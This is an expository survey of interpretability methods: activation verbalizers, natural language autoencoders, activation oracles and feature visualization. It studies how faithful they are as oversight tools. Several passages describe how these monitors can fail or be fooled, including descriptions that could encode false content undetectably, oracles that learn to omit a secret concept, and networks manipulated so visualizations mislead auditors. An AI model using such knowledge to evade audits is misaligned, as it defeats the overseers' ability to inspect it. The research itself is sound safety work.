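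In their first experiment, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and a question, but no activations. The questions came from earlier tests of verbalizers and covered six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. With Llama-3.1-8B, this baseline answered 64 percent correctly on average, the same as a verbalizer trained on LatentQA. Patchscopes scored 38 percent, even though it had one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and only one attempt had to contain the answer. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68 percent, the trained verbalizer 61 and Patchscopes 27. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target model beyond the text that model was given.

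The verbalizer could still have used the activations in some other way, so the second experiment tested whether the activations contain enough of the input text to explain the scores. The researchers trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations at layer 15, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text alone. This method scored 64 percent on average, compared with 61 percent for the trained verbalizer reading the same layer. A verbalizer could do equally well by recovering the question's subject and looking up the answer in its own memory.

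To separate what the target had learned from what the verbalizer had learned, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the target on their biographies. In the first dataset, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes suited the name. The trained verbalizer gave the right country 72 percent of the time. In the second dataset, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and the score fell to 3 percent. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was mostly inferring attributes from the names.

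A third dataset used made-up names and attributes, which give a model no basis for guessing. The researchers varied which of the two models had learned them. The table gives accuracy averaged over six attributes.

| Who has learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

The last row is the most damaging result. The target had learned nothing about these people, so a faithful description of its activations could not have included their favourite foods. The verbalizers still did as well as when the target had learned the facts, because they identified the names and answered using facts from their own training.

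The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. They come from a version of the data with more possible answers, which made a correct guess less likely. The activations may also have contained little information about the answers. When both models had learned the facts, a linear probe on the target's activations scored only 18 to 38 percent, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The target could answer questions about these people, but it may not yet have retrieved the answers at the layers studied.

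The zeros also do not show that verbalizers can never convey privileged information. Karvonen and colleagues report that their more broadly trained oracles recovered biographical facts that a target model had learned in fine-tuning and that were not in its input. Li and colleagues studied only models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly used question answering. Their controls, which were to ask the verbalizer the same questions without the activations and to test it on facts that only one of the two models knows, are useful for any method.

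### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

The text an NLA produces must contain information about the particular activation it describes, because the AR has to rebuild the activation from that text. This seems to answer the criticism, but the information need not be in the text's literal meaning.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that shows the difference. Researchers asked Claude for false statements related to each snippet and used them for the warm start of one NLA. A second NLA had the usual warm start. Before reinforcement learning, the first NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the second. By the end, the figures were 0.68 and 0.70. Yet a Claude judge rated 99.3 percent of the first NLA's claims about the text implausible.

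The normal NLA was not reliable either. The judge rated 7.6 percent of its claims plausible, down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning. The training hardly corrected false text that helped the AR, though it did remove useless text. In another run, the researchers had added a sentence to every warm-start description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping the AR.

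False descriptions could be useful in at least two ways. First, a few true words may provide most of the information the AR uses. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, and an NLA with only the closing paragraph of each description reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods were related to the text, so the AR could learn which kinds of falsehood go with which kinds of text. The experiment used one small model and a modest amount of data, and the judge assessed claims about the text, not about the model's computation.

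An extreme case shows why no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose an AV writes "dogs" whenever the text is about cats, and "cats" whenever it is about dogs. An AR that learns the swap rebuilds every activation as well as it would from true descriptions. Denamganaï proves the general version. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. If the AV applies σ to everything it writes and the AR undoes it before reading, then

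(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

where ∘ means that the function on the right runs first. The relabelling cancels, so every score that depends only on the rebuilt activations stays the same. A person who reads the relabelled text at face value may now believe something false. The proof doesn't say that real NLAs do this, and the warm start and the penalty on drifting both favour ordinary English. It says that the score could not reveal it.

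Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests would not detect the swapped cats and dogs, because a false statement keeps the same error when translated into French. In some of their early runs without a warm start, the text did become garbled while the FVE rose.

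An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained. The J-space parts that redirected answers to two-step questions made up less of the variance than that, so an NLA could score well and still miss something that determines an answer.

### Changing what reconstruction rewards

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a different reward could produce more truthful descriptions. The researchers first repeated Anthropic's method on three open models. They scored separately how informative the descriptions were and how many claims the source text did not support. Both scores rose as reconstruction improved. An index combining unsupported claims with writing defects correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat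 in its Claude models, so the rise in unsupported claims may depend on the model or the scoring method.

The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models also seem to produce descriptions that identify the right text but get most of its details wrong. A judge that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time, yet 76 to 93 percent of the descriptions' claims were not supported by the text.

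Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared error. If a description z is compatible with several activations, the AR's best guess is their average direction. With every vector scaled to length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the mean of the activations compatible with z. Only the mean counts. Imagine four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. Their mean is zero, so the lowest error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right also average to zero, and the error is still 2. The AV earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

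Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies halfway between up and right, the word "horizontal" identifies the original as right, so the AV is rewarded for using it. Averaged over many noise levels, the reward favors descriptions that narrow down the whole distribution of possible activations.

On all three models, the new reward kept most of the gain in usefulness and reduced the share of unsupported claims, from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma-3-12B and from 81 to 73 percent for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Most claims still lacked support, however. The relabelling argument also still applies, since a reconstructor that removes noise could undo a swap of cats and dogs just as easily. Lek and colleagues note that their reward favours predicting the activation and may still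 reward unsupported wording.

### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï approaches NLAs through emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents develop signals. In a typical experiment, a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener acts on it. The signals get their meaning only from the convention the two settle into. In NLA training, the listener rebuilds the object. A person using an NLA for oversight must instead decide which of several accounts is true, and training never requires the AV to write anything that would rule out a false one.

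Denamganaï measured this second ability on about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. A judge model read the NLA's description and picked the account that the description supported. The score is the share of false versions that rank below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

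Some false versions look odd even without evidence. As a control, the judge repeated the task with a description from a different conversation, and the measure of success is the improvement over that floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

Qwen's score was 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12 percent, and Gemma's gain was about 26 percent. The gain was 99.7 percent when the same judge read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation they came from. Qwen's score on this was 0.857 when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

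A private code between the AV and the AR did not explain the failure. For Qwen, the AR from Gemma's NLA recovered as much information from the descriptions as the AR trained with them. For Gemma, the model's own AR did somewhat better, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

Part of the problem may be that a single activation near the end of a conversation doesn't hold the details that separate the accounts. A linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17 percent, and only 5 percent when the true account was reworded. Other decoders did no better than the NLA. The logit lens gained at most 7 percent and an activation oracle gained 19 percent, but the oracle was at a disadvantage because it received only the request "Describe this text." and an activation from a layer it wasn't trained on.

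A second test concerned whether a hint in the prompt had changed Qwen's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. Denamganaï ran multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D, to find out whether it changed the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, so the information was present. However, the NLA verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them gained no more than 8 percent.

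### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

Such omissions can be systematic. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations.

Oracles were worse at naming a secret word when they had been trained on a copy of the model with the same secret. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on copies with a different secret and 35 percent for oracles trained on copies with the same secret. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle from the "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

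The original oracle could still usually name the word from the same activations, and a probe could identify it inside the oracle that failed to say it. The logit lens showed the word falling in rank through that oracle's later layers. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuned changes from layers 18 to 23, the word became more probable again.

The oracle probably learned to disregard the secret because it left a trace in nearly every training activation but was never the answer to a training question. The study covers five words and one base model. The effect was much smaller in copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and every oracle did worse on those copies. Still, training an oracle on the suspect model, which seems a natural way to prepare an audit, could hide what the auditor is looking for.

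## Feature visualization: synthesizing the input that most excites a unit

The methods described so far turn components into words. For networks that process images, researchers can instead compute a picture that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. They call the procedure activation maximization and the picture a feature visualization. The procedure needs no second model to interpret the unit, because the unit's own activation is the score for each candidate picture. However, very different pictures can score equally highly, and the optimizer's settings determine which one the procedure produces.

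### Climbing the gradient

Let f(x) be a unit's response to an image x. The unit can be a neuron, an output class, a direction, or a channel, which is one filter that a convolutional network applies at every position in the image. The goal is to find

x* = arg max f(x),

the image with the highest response. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the image changes. Researchers usually start from random noise and repeat an update that *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes as

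x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x.

For each pixel, the gradient ∂f(x)/∂x gives how fast the response would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The step size η controls how much the pixel values change at each step. After enough steps, the image approaches a local maximum, where no small change raises the response. A different starting image can lead to a different local maximum.

The result also depends on which number the optimizer maximizes. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images of an output class by maximizing its logit than by maximizing its softmax probability, possibly because the optimizer can raise the probability by making the other classes less likely, without adding any feature of the class to the image. For a direction v, *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximizes the cosine similarity between v and the image's activation. *SALVE* (2025) applies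 the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### The argument for optimizing instead of searching

A simpler way to learn what a unit responds to is to find the photographs in a large dataset that activate it most. Olah and colleagues argued that optimization can show more, because it separates what makes the unit respond from what only tends to appear alongside it. For example, if a unit responds only to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will still show whole faces, because the two nearly always appear together. Optimization that starts from noise favors adding a face around the eye only if the face raises the response.

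The argument assumes that the optimization method itself adds nothing to the picture, and that one picture can represent the unit. Olah and colleagues showed that the second assumption often fails. A picture optimized for one channel of the network Inception V1 contained eyes and downward curves, as if the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several pictures at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

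Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single picture could have represented it. However, rewarding variety among the generated images can introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

### Constraints and what they add to the picture

Without constraints on the image, activation maximization mostly produces noise. Olah and colleagues got images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activated the unit. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Layers that reduce an image's resolution may be part of the cause, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* describes the same problem for directions computed from examples of a concept.

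The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images:

x* = arg max [f(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *SALVE*, for instance, penalizes large pixel values and also total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The penalty can determine which pattern dominates the image. Suppose an image contains an amount a of a smooth curve and an amount b of a fine checkerboard, and the unit's response is 2a + 3b. With the penalty a² + b², the best image has a = 1 and b = 1.5, so the checkerboard dominates. If the penalty on the checkerboard is ten times as large, the best image for the same unit has a = 1 and b = 0.15, and a reader sees a curve. If photographs hardly ever contain the checkerboard, the second image is the better guide to how the unit behaves on photographs, but it barely shows the pattern to which the unit is most sensitive.

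Olah and colleagues arrange the possible constraints on a spectrum. At one end is unconstrained optimization, which gives adversarial noise, and at the other is a search through real photographs, which brings back the misleading correlations. They distinguish three families in between:

- Frequency penalties blur the image or penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. They suppress noise but also real edges.
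- Random transformations shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a model trained on real pictures considers likely. They give the most realistic results.

Most pictures in the 2017 article took 2,560 optimization steps, with the image shifted by up to 16 pixels, rotated by up to 5 degrees and rescaled by up to 5 percent. The optimizer also adjusted the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, which made fine patterns grow more slowly. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which picture it finds.

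These settings worked less well on larger networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a stricter constraint called MACO. An image's Fourier transform describes it as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimizes only the phases. This keeps noise from dominating the picture without a learned image model.

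Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make precise what a penalty contributes. The image that maximizes f(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under the distribution

π(x) ∝ exp(f(x)) · exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor encodes assumptions about what images look like, which the researcher chose before looking at the unit. If the penalty favours smooth images, the picture will be smooth whether or not smoothness affects the unit's activation.

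Zhou and colleagues add that even with a perfect theory of images, the single most probable image can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but an ordinary sequence contains about 600 heads. Similarly, a feature visualization can combine everything that raises the unit's response into one image unlike any the network would normally receive.

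When a visualization uses a learned prior, it is unclear how much of the picture the image model supplied. Olah and colleagues raised this problem in 2017, and an experiment by Zhou and colleagues illustrates it. They generated images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and guided it towards a high response from one feature of the vision model DINOv3. They also guided it, with varying strength, towards a fixed text prompt, using CLIP to score the match. Across four images, the feature's response stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed completely. A high response therefore did little to determine what the picture showed, and the outside guidance determined the rest.

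### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

If a feature visualization shows what a unit detects, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of Inception V1. Participants saw reference images that produced very high or very low responses in a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

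In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82 percent with synthetic references and 92 percent with photographs. Without references, it was close to chance. When participants answered correctly, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy under the same conditions was 72 percent with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy was 64 percent with synthetic images and 73 percent with photographs.

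People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who did not, so unfamiliarity with the strange pictures does not explain the gap. Channels that researchers had selected as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

The photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how networks process natural images, so an explanation method should help with those images. The synthetic images were still informative, since 82 percent is far above chance. But the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses, which made the task as easy as possible. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a reader could achieve on ordinary images.

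This experiment did not directly test the argument for optimization, which is that it separates causes from correlations. A person could choose the right photograph by recognizing a dog, without knowing whether the channel responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Comments on the first study, including some from Olah, led to a second, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), which asked participants to predict the effect of an intervention on the image.

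The experimenters made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

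The study tested 50 crowdsourced participants in each of five conditions, which differed only in the nine reference images. Two of the researchers also completed all the trials to estimate how well an expert could do.

| Reference images | Crowdsourced participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
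| Photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Each kind of reference image helped a little, and the synthetic ones had no significant advantage over the others. Simple rules that ignore the channel came close to the participants' scores. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, or the one whose hidden area had less contrast, gave 63 percent. Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs (0.14 versus 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

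This is strong evidence against the claim that these pictures help people understand causes better than photographs do, but weaker evidence that the pictures contain no causal information. A large square often covers several features at once, and some trials were hard because the two copies produced similar responses. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference between the responses. It also varied widely between channels, and for most of them it was close to chance or only slightly above. On the project page for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, the researchers still consider the method important for interpretability, provided that people expect less of it.

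### Networks built to have misleading visualizations

A visualization shows a unit's response to a synthetic image unlike ordinary photographs, and that response need not be related to the unit's behaviour on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by modifying networks so that the two were unrelated.

Visualizing the output units of one modified Inception V1 produced pictures of other classes, or even the *Mona Lisa*. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A different modification to ResNet-50 made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Both modifications work because optimized images differ enough from photographs that a network can treat the two differently.

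There is no reason to suspect such tampering in an ordinary research model, but the result matters for audits, where a company might want to hide from a regulator how its model works. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an auditor who did not train the model should not rely on feature visualizations. Using the photographs that most excite a unit would not solve the problem, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate those as well.

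### Different activations in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues used the idea behind the modified networks to devise a test for unmodified ones. If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They applied this test to the output units of a standard Inception V1, because each output unit has a known meaning. They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a visualization and those for a photograph of the same class.

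On a scale where 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of two from different classes, the visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The low scores continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects. A difference in only the earliest layers would not matter much, since those layers detect colours and simple textures, and a good picture of a cat need not have the texture of a photograph. An unusual style of image does not seem to explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contained none of the ImageNet classes. Photographs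 of the same class within these datasets were still much more similar to each other, except in the last few layers.

They interpret the result as showing that the network processes visualizations along different paths. The correlations support a narrower conclusion, because they compare activations position by position. A picture with cat faces scattered across it could score low even if it activated the same face detectors as a photograph. Averaging each channel over the whole image before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from layout. The test also covered only output classes and one visualization method, so it doesn't show whether visualizations of units in the middle of a network would give similar results.

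Passing the test would not prove that a visualization is correct. The photographs that most activate a unit pass simply because they are photographs, even when they mislead a reader about what caused the unit's response.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

Better constraints might remove the noise and the unusual activations, but a visualization would still show only the input that excites a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this guarantees little about how the unit responds to other inputs.

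They treat a unit as a function f from images to responses, with every pixel and every response between 0 and 1. They also assume a perfect optimizer, which gives the reader the image x_max with the highest response, the image x_min with the lowest, and both responses, f_max and f_min. The reader may then use any rule to turn these four items into a prediction g(x) for every possible image.

One rule is to ignore the pictures and always predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2. The error can then never exceed half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem states that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every unit in a neural network, there is another possible unit f′ with the same four items, and an image x, such that

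|f′(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

The proof constructs two units that share the same extremes but differ as much as possible in between. For an image of a single pixel with value x, both units have their lowest response, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. Unit A stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. Unit B rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, unit A responds with 0 and unit B with 1.

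Both units have the same visualization, so the reader's rule must make the same prediction p for both. The error is p for unit A and 1 − p for unit B, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. Neural networks can represent any function made of straight pieces exactly, so both units are possible. (The flat stretches mean that other images tie for the highest or lowest response. Giving them a very slight slope would remove the ties and barely change the gap.)

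The same pair of units shows that the reader cannot tell whether a new image's response is closer to the highest or the lowest value. Knowing that the response never falls as x grows does not help, because units A and B both rise steadily. Knowing that the function is convex, or bowl-shaped, still leaves a possible error of at least a quarter of the range. The visualization is sufficient if the response is a straight-line function of a single number, because two points determine a line. Knowing that the response changes only slowly with the image also helps, because images close to x_max must then produce strong responses too.

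The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, not how often readers go wrong, so it is consistent with the study by Borowski and colleagues, whose participants predicted responses well above chance. Their guesses happened to suit the units they saw, but for each of those units there is another possible unit with the same pictures for which the same guesses would fail. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on photographs ever produces units of this second kind, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

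The argument also applies to photographs, since two units can share their five or ten most activating photographs and still respond differently to others. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. It does support testing a unit on images that activate it moderately, which neither method shows.

If simpler functions are easier to infer from their extremes, simpler units should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units from an earlier study, in which two of them had measured how well people predict each unit's responses. They started the optimizer from the photographs that most excited each unit and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. People tended to predict responses better for units whose paths were straighter at the start, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score.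 A second measure, how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Newer methods

Recent methods do more than maximize the unit's response. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images, such as the photographs or image patches that activate the unit most. For each channel, it sorts the activation values of the synthetic image and of the references, and minimizes the squared differences between the sorted values. This penalizes an image that repeats the same dog face twenty times, because it has more high values than the references.

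The references bring back correlations that optimization was supposed to remove. If a unit detects birds' beaks and most of its references also show grass, the generated image would show grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. The resulting images are much more recognizable than those of earlier methods, although complicated spatial arrangements are still difficult. This makes them easier to understand, but they are recognizable partly because the method copies the statistics of real images. The similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues would also be a less independent check here, since the optimization already makes the activations more like those for photographs.

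Zhou and colleagues replace the single best picture with a sample of pictures. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images, measured by KL divergence, while its average response reaches a chosen level. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β f(x)),

where a larger β gives a higher average response. Suppose 90 percent of images give a response of 0 and 10 percent give a response of 2. With β = 1, the second group's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e² = 0.74, while the first group's stays at 0.9. The second group then makes up 45 percent of the sample. The method makes strongly activating images more common and keeps the others, so it avoids both a sharp cut-off and a single extreme picture.

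In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p, and the gradient of the response guides each of its steps. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with MACO and with a method that searches for text prompts to guide an image generator. They used 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3, and tuned each method to reach a similar response. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made them. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for the prompt search. The raters' written descriptions also agreed slightly more for the new method.

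These ratings measure clarity, not accuracy. A diffusion model draws recognizable things whatever guides it, so a clear theme may come partly from the diffusion model itself. The study also left real photographs out of the rating, although Borowski and colleagues had found them the harder comparison. Asking raters to predict the features' responses to new images would test whether the clearer pictures are also more informative. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can miss unnatural patterns that affect the model.

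Another reply to the criticism is to use activation maximization without having anyone interpret the picture. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) looks for pairs of directions, one for reading a concept from an activation and one along which the network writes it. To check a pair, the researchers optimized an image for the reading direction and compared the direction in which its activations moved with the proposed writing direction. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, this comparison gave a cosine similarity above 0.7 for about 90 percent of the pairs. Noise in the picture matters less for this test because no one has to recognize what it shows, but the activations may still move in ways they never would for photographs.

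*Probing the Probes* also uses the pictures to compare two ways of computing a concept's direction. For six concepts, such as "boat" and "horse", the two methods gave largely consistent pictures. This suggests that the two directions capture similar content, though pictures made with the same optimizer and settings will share some features anyway.

### Showing the picture to a biological neuron

In an artificial network, a unit's strong response to its optimized image is not evidence for an interpretation of the unit, because the image was optimized to produce that response. Neuroscientists can run a more demanding test, called a closed-loop experiment. They record a neuron's responses to many images, train an artificial network to predict those responses, and optimize an image to maximize the predicted response. They then show the image to the animal and measure the neuron's actual response.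 Geirhos and colleagues mention several applications of feature visualization in neuroscience from 2019, including Inception Loops, a method that uses such predictive networks.

The measurement can prove the prediction wrong. If the optimizer has exploited an error in the predictive network, as it exploits fine noise in an image classifier, the real neuron should respond weakly. A strong response shows that the predictive network was right about an image unlike the ones it learned from, but not that the image summarizes the neuron's function. If units A and B from the proof were neurons, a closed-loop test of the best image alone would not distinguish them. Researchers would also have to show each neuron images predicted to produce intermediate responses, or versions of the best image with parts removed.

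Studies of human brains often generate images without measuring how the brain responds to them. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. The scans measure the activity of whole brain regions, not single neurons. The researchers trained a model to rearrange CLIP's image vectors according to a region's activity, which let them move an image's vector towards high or low activity. A diffusion model then generated an image from the new vector.

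They compared their method with an earlier one, BrainACTIV, on seven brain regions. Their pictures lowered the predicted activity in all seven, while BrainACTIV's did so in only three. The results for raising activity were mixed. In a region that responds to faces, for example, the new method raised predicted activity by 0.89 standard deviations and BrainACTIV by 0.98.

All these figures are predictions from another artificial network, because no one viewed the new pictures in a scanner. They show that the pictures have the intended effect on that network. Zhao and colleagues propose using the pictures as stimuli in closed-loop experiments, which would measure whether they have the same effect on a brain.

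## Generating images from a projected subspace

An optimizer can adjust an image to match a whole vector as well as to excite a single unit. If a researcher first projects the vector onto a subspace, the image should show what that subspace encodes. Materzyńska and colleagues generated images this way to check their claim that CLIP's image encoder represents a word's spelling separately from the appearance of the thing it names.

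CLIP easily confuses the text in an image with the objects shown. When someone attaches a sheet of paper reading "iPad" to an apple, its classification shifts from "apple" towards "iPad". Materzyńska and colleagues also used the image encoder to match photographs with images of printed class names. The right name came first for 10.6 percent of ImageNet photographs, far more than chance. The encoder therefore represents a printed word and pictures of the thing it names somewhat similarly. But CLIP could also read meaningless strings. Given an image of random letters, it picked the right string from 20,000 candidates 62 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for English words. Its ability to read therefore doesn't seem to depend on meaning, and might use a separate subspace.

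### Training the two projections

Each training example had five parts: an ImageNet photograph, its class label, a string of 3 to 10 letters, a picture of that string on a white background, and the photograph with the string printed over it. Half the strings were English words and half random letters. CLIP converted each part into a vector z of 512 numbers. Training adjusted only a matrix W with k rows, which maps z to a shorter vector Wz.

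The loss had the same contrastive form as CLIP's own, but with six kinds of pair:

- The spelling pairs matched the picture of the string with the string, the overprinted photograph with the string, and the overprinted photograph with the picture of the string.
- The visual pairs matched the photograph with its label, the overprinted photograph with the label, and the overprinted photograph with the original.

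The "learn to spell" projection minimizes

L = (spelling losses) − (visual losses) + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖,

and "forget to spell" swaps the signs of the first two terms. The final versions left out some of the subtracted losses because this gave better results. The last term, with γ = 0.5, is zero when the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors. In that case W keeps the part of z that lies in a k-dimensional subspace without stretching it. The penalty matters a great deal. Without it, the "forget to spell" projection classified only 13 percent of photographs correctly, compared with 50 percent with it.

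Materzyńska and colleagues chose the subspace sizes by trial. For the spelling subspace, they tried values of k, the number of dimensions, from 32 to 512 in steps of 32, and 64 worked best. For the subspace that ignores spelling, 256 worked best. The table shows how often the nearest match was correct on the validation data.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | "Learn to spell" (64) | "Forget to spell" (256) |
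|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of an English word to its string | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Picture of random letters to its string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Photograph to its class | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Overprinted photograph to its class | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |

These scores are good evidence that the two abilities can be separated. They don't show that each projection has lost the other kind of information, because they only measure matching by similarity. The training objective pushed some pairs apart, which can make information harder to detect by similarity without removing it. A probe trained on the "forget to spell" vectors could check whether the letters are still recoverable.

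Here "orthogonal" describes the rows within each matrix, which the penalty makes perpendicular to one another. The two matrices came from separate training runs, and nothing forces their subspaces to be perpendicular to each other, so the subspaces may share directions.

### Drawing inside a projection

To generate the images, Materzyńska and colleagues used VQGAN, a network that turns a grid of codes into a picture. The procedure starts from a random code and adjusts it until the CLIP vector f(x) of the picture x is as close as possible to the CLIP vector g(y) of the prompt y. To draw inside a projection, they compared the projected vectors instead:

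score(x) = cos(W f(x), W g(y)).

They generated images for 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings from the validation set, using ordinary CLIP and each of the two projections. For prompts such as "peas" and "police", the ordinary CLIP images showed the thing along with letters from the word. The "forget to spell" images showed the thing without the letters, and the "learn to spell" images showed imperfect but legible letters.

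The researchers ran text-recognition software on the images and counted a detection when it found a word that covered more than 10 percent of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Over all prompts, the detection rate for "learn to spell" was 25.4 percentage points above that of ordinary CLIP and 54.9 points above that of "forget to spell". The gaps were larger for English words than for nonsense strings. Images made with ordinary CLIP tend to contain letters when the prompt is a nonsense string, probably because the string has no other meaning to depict.

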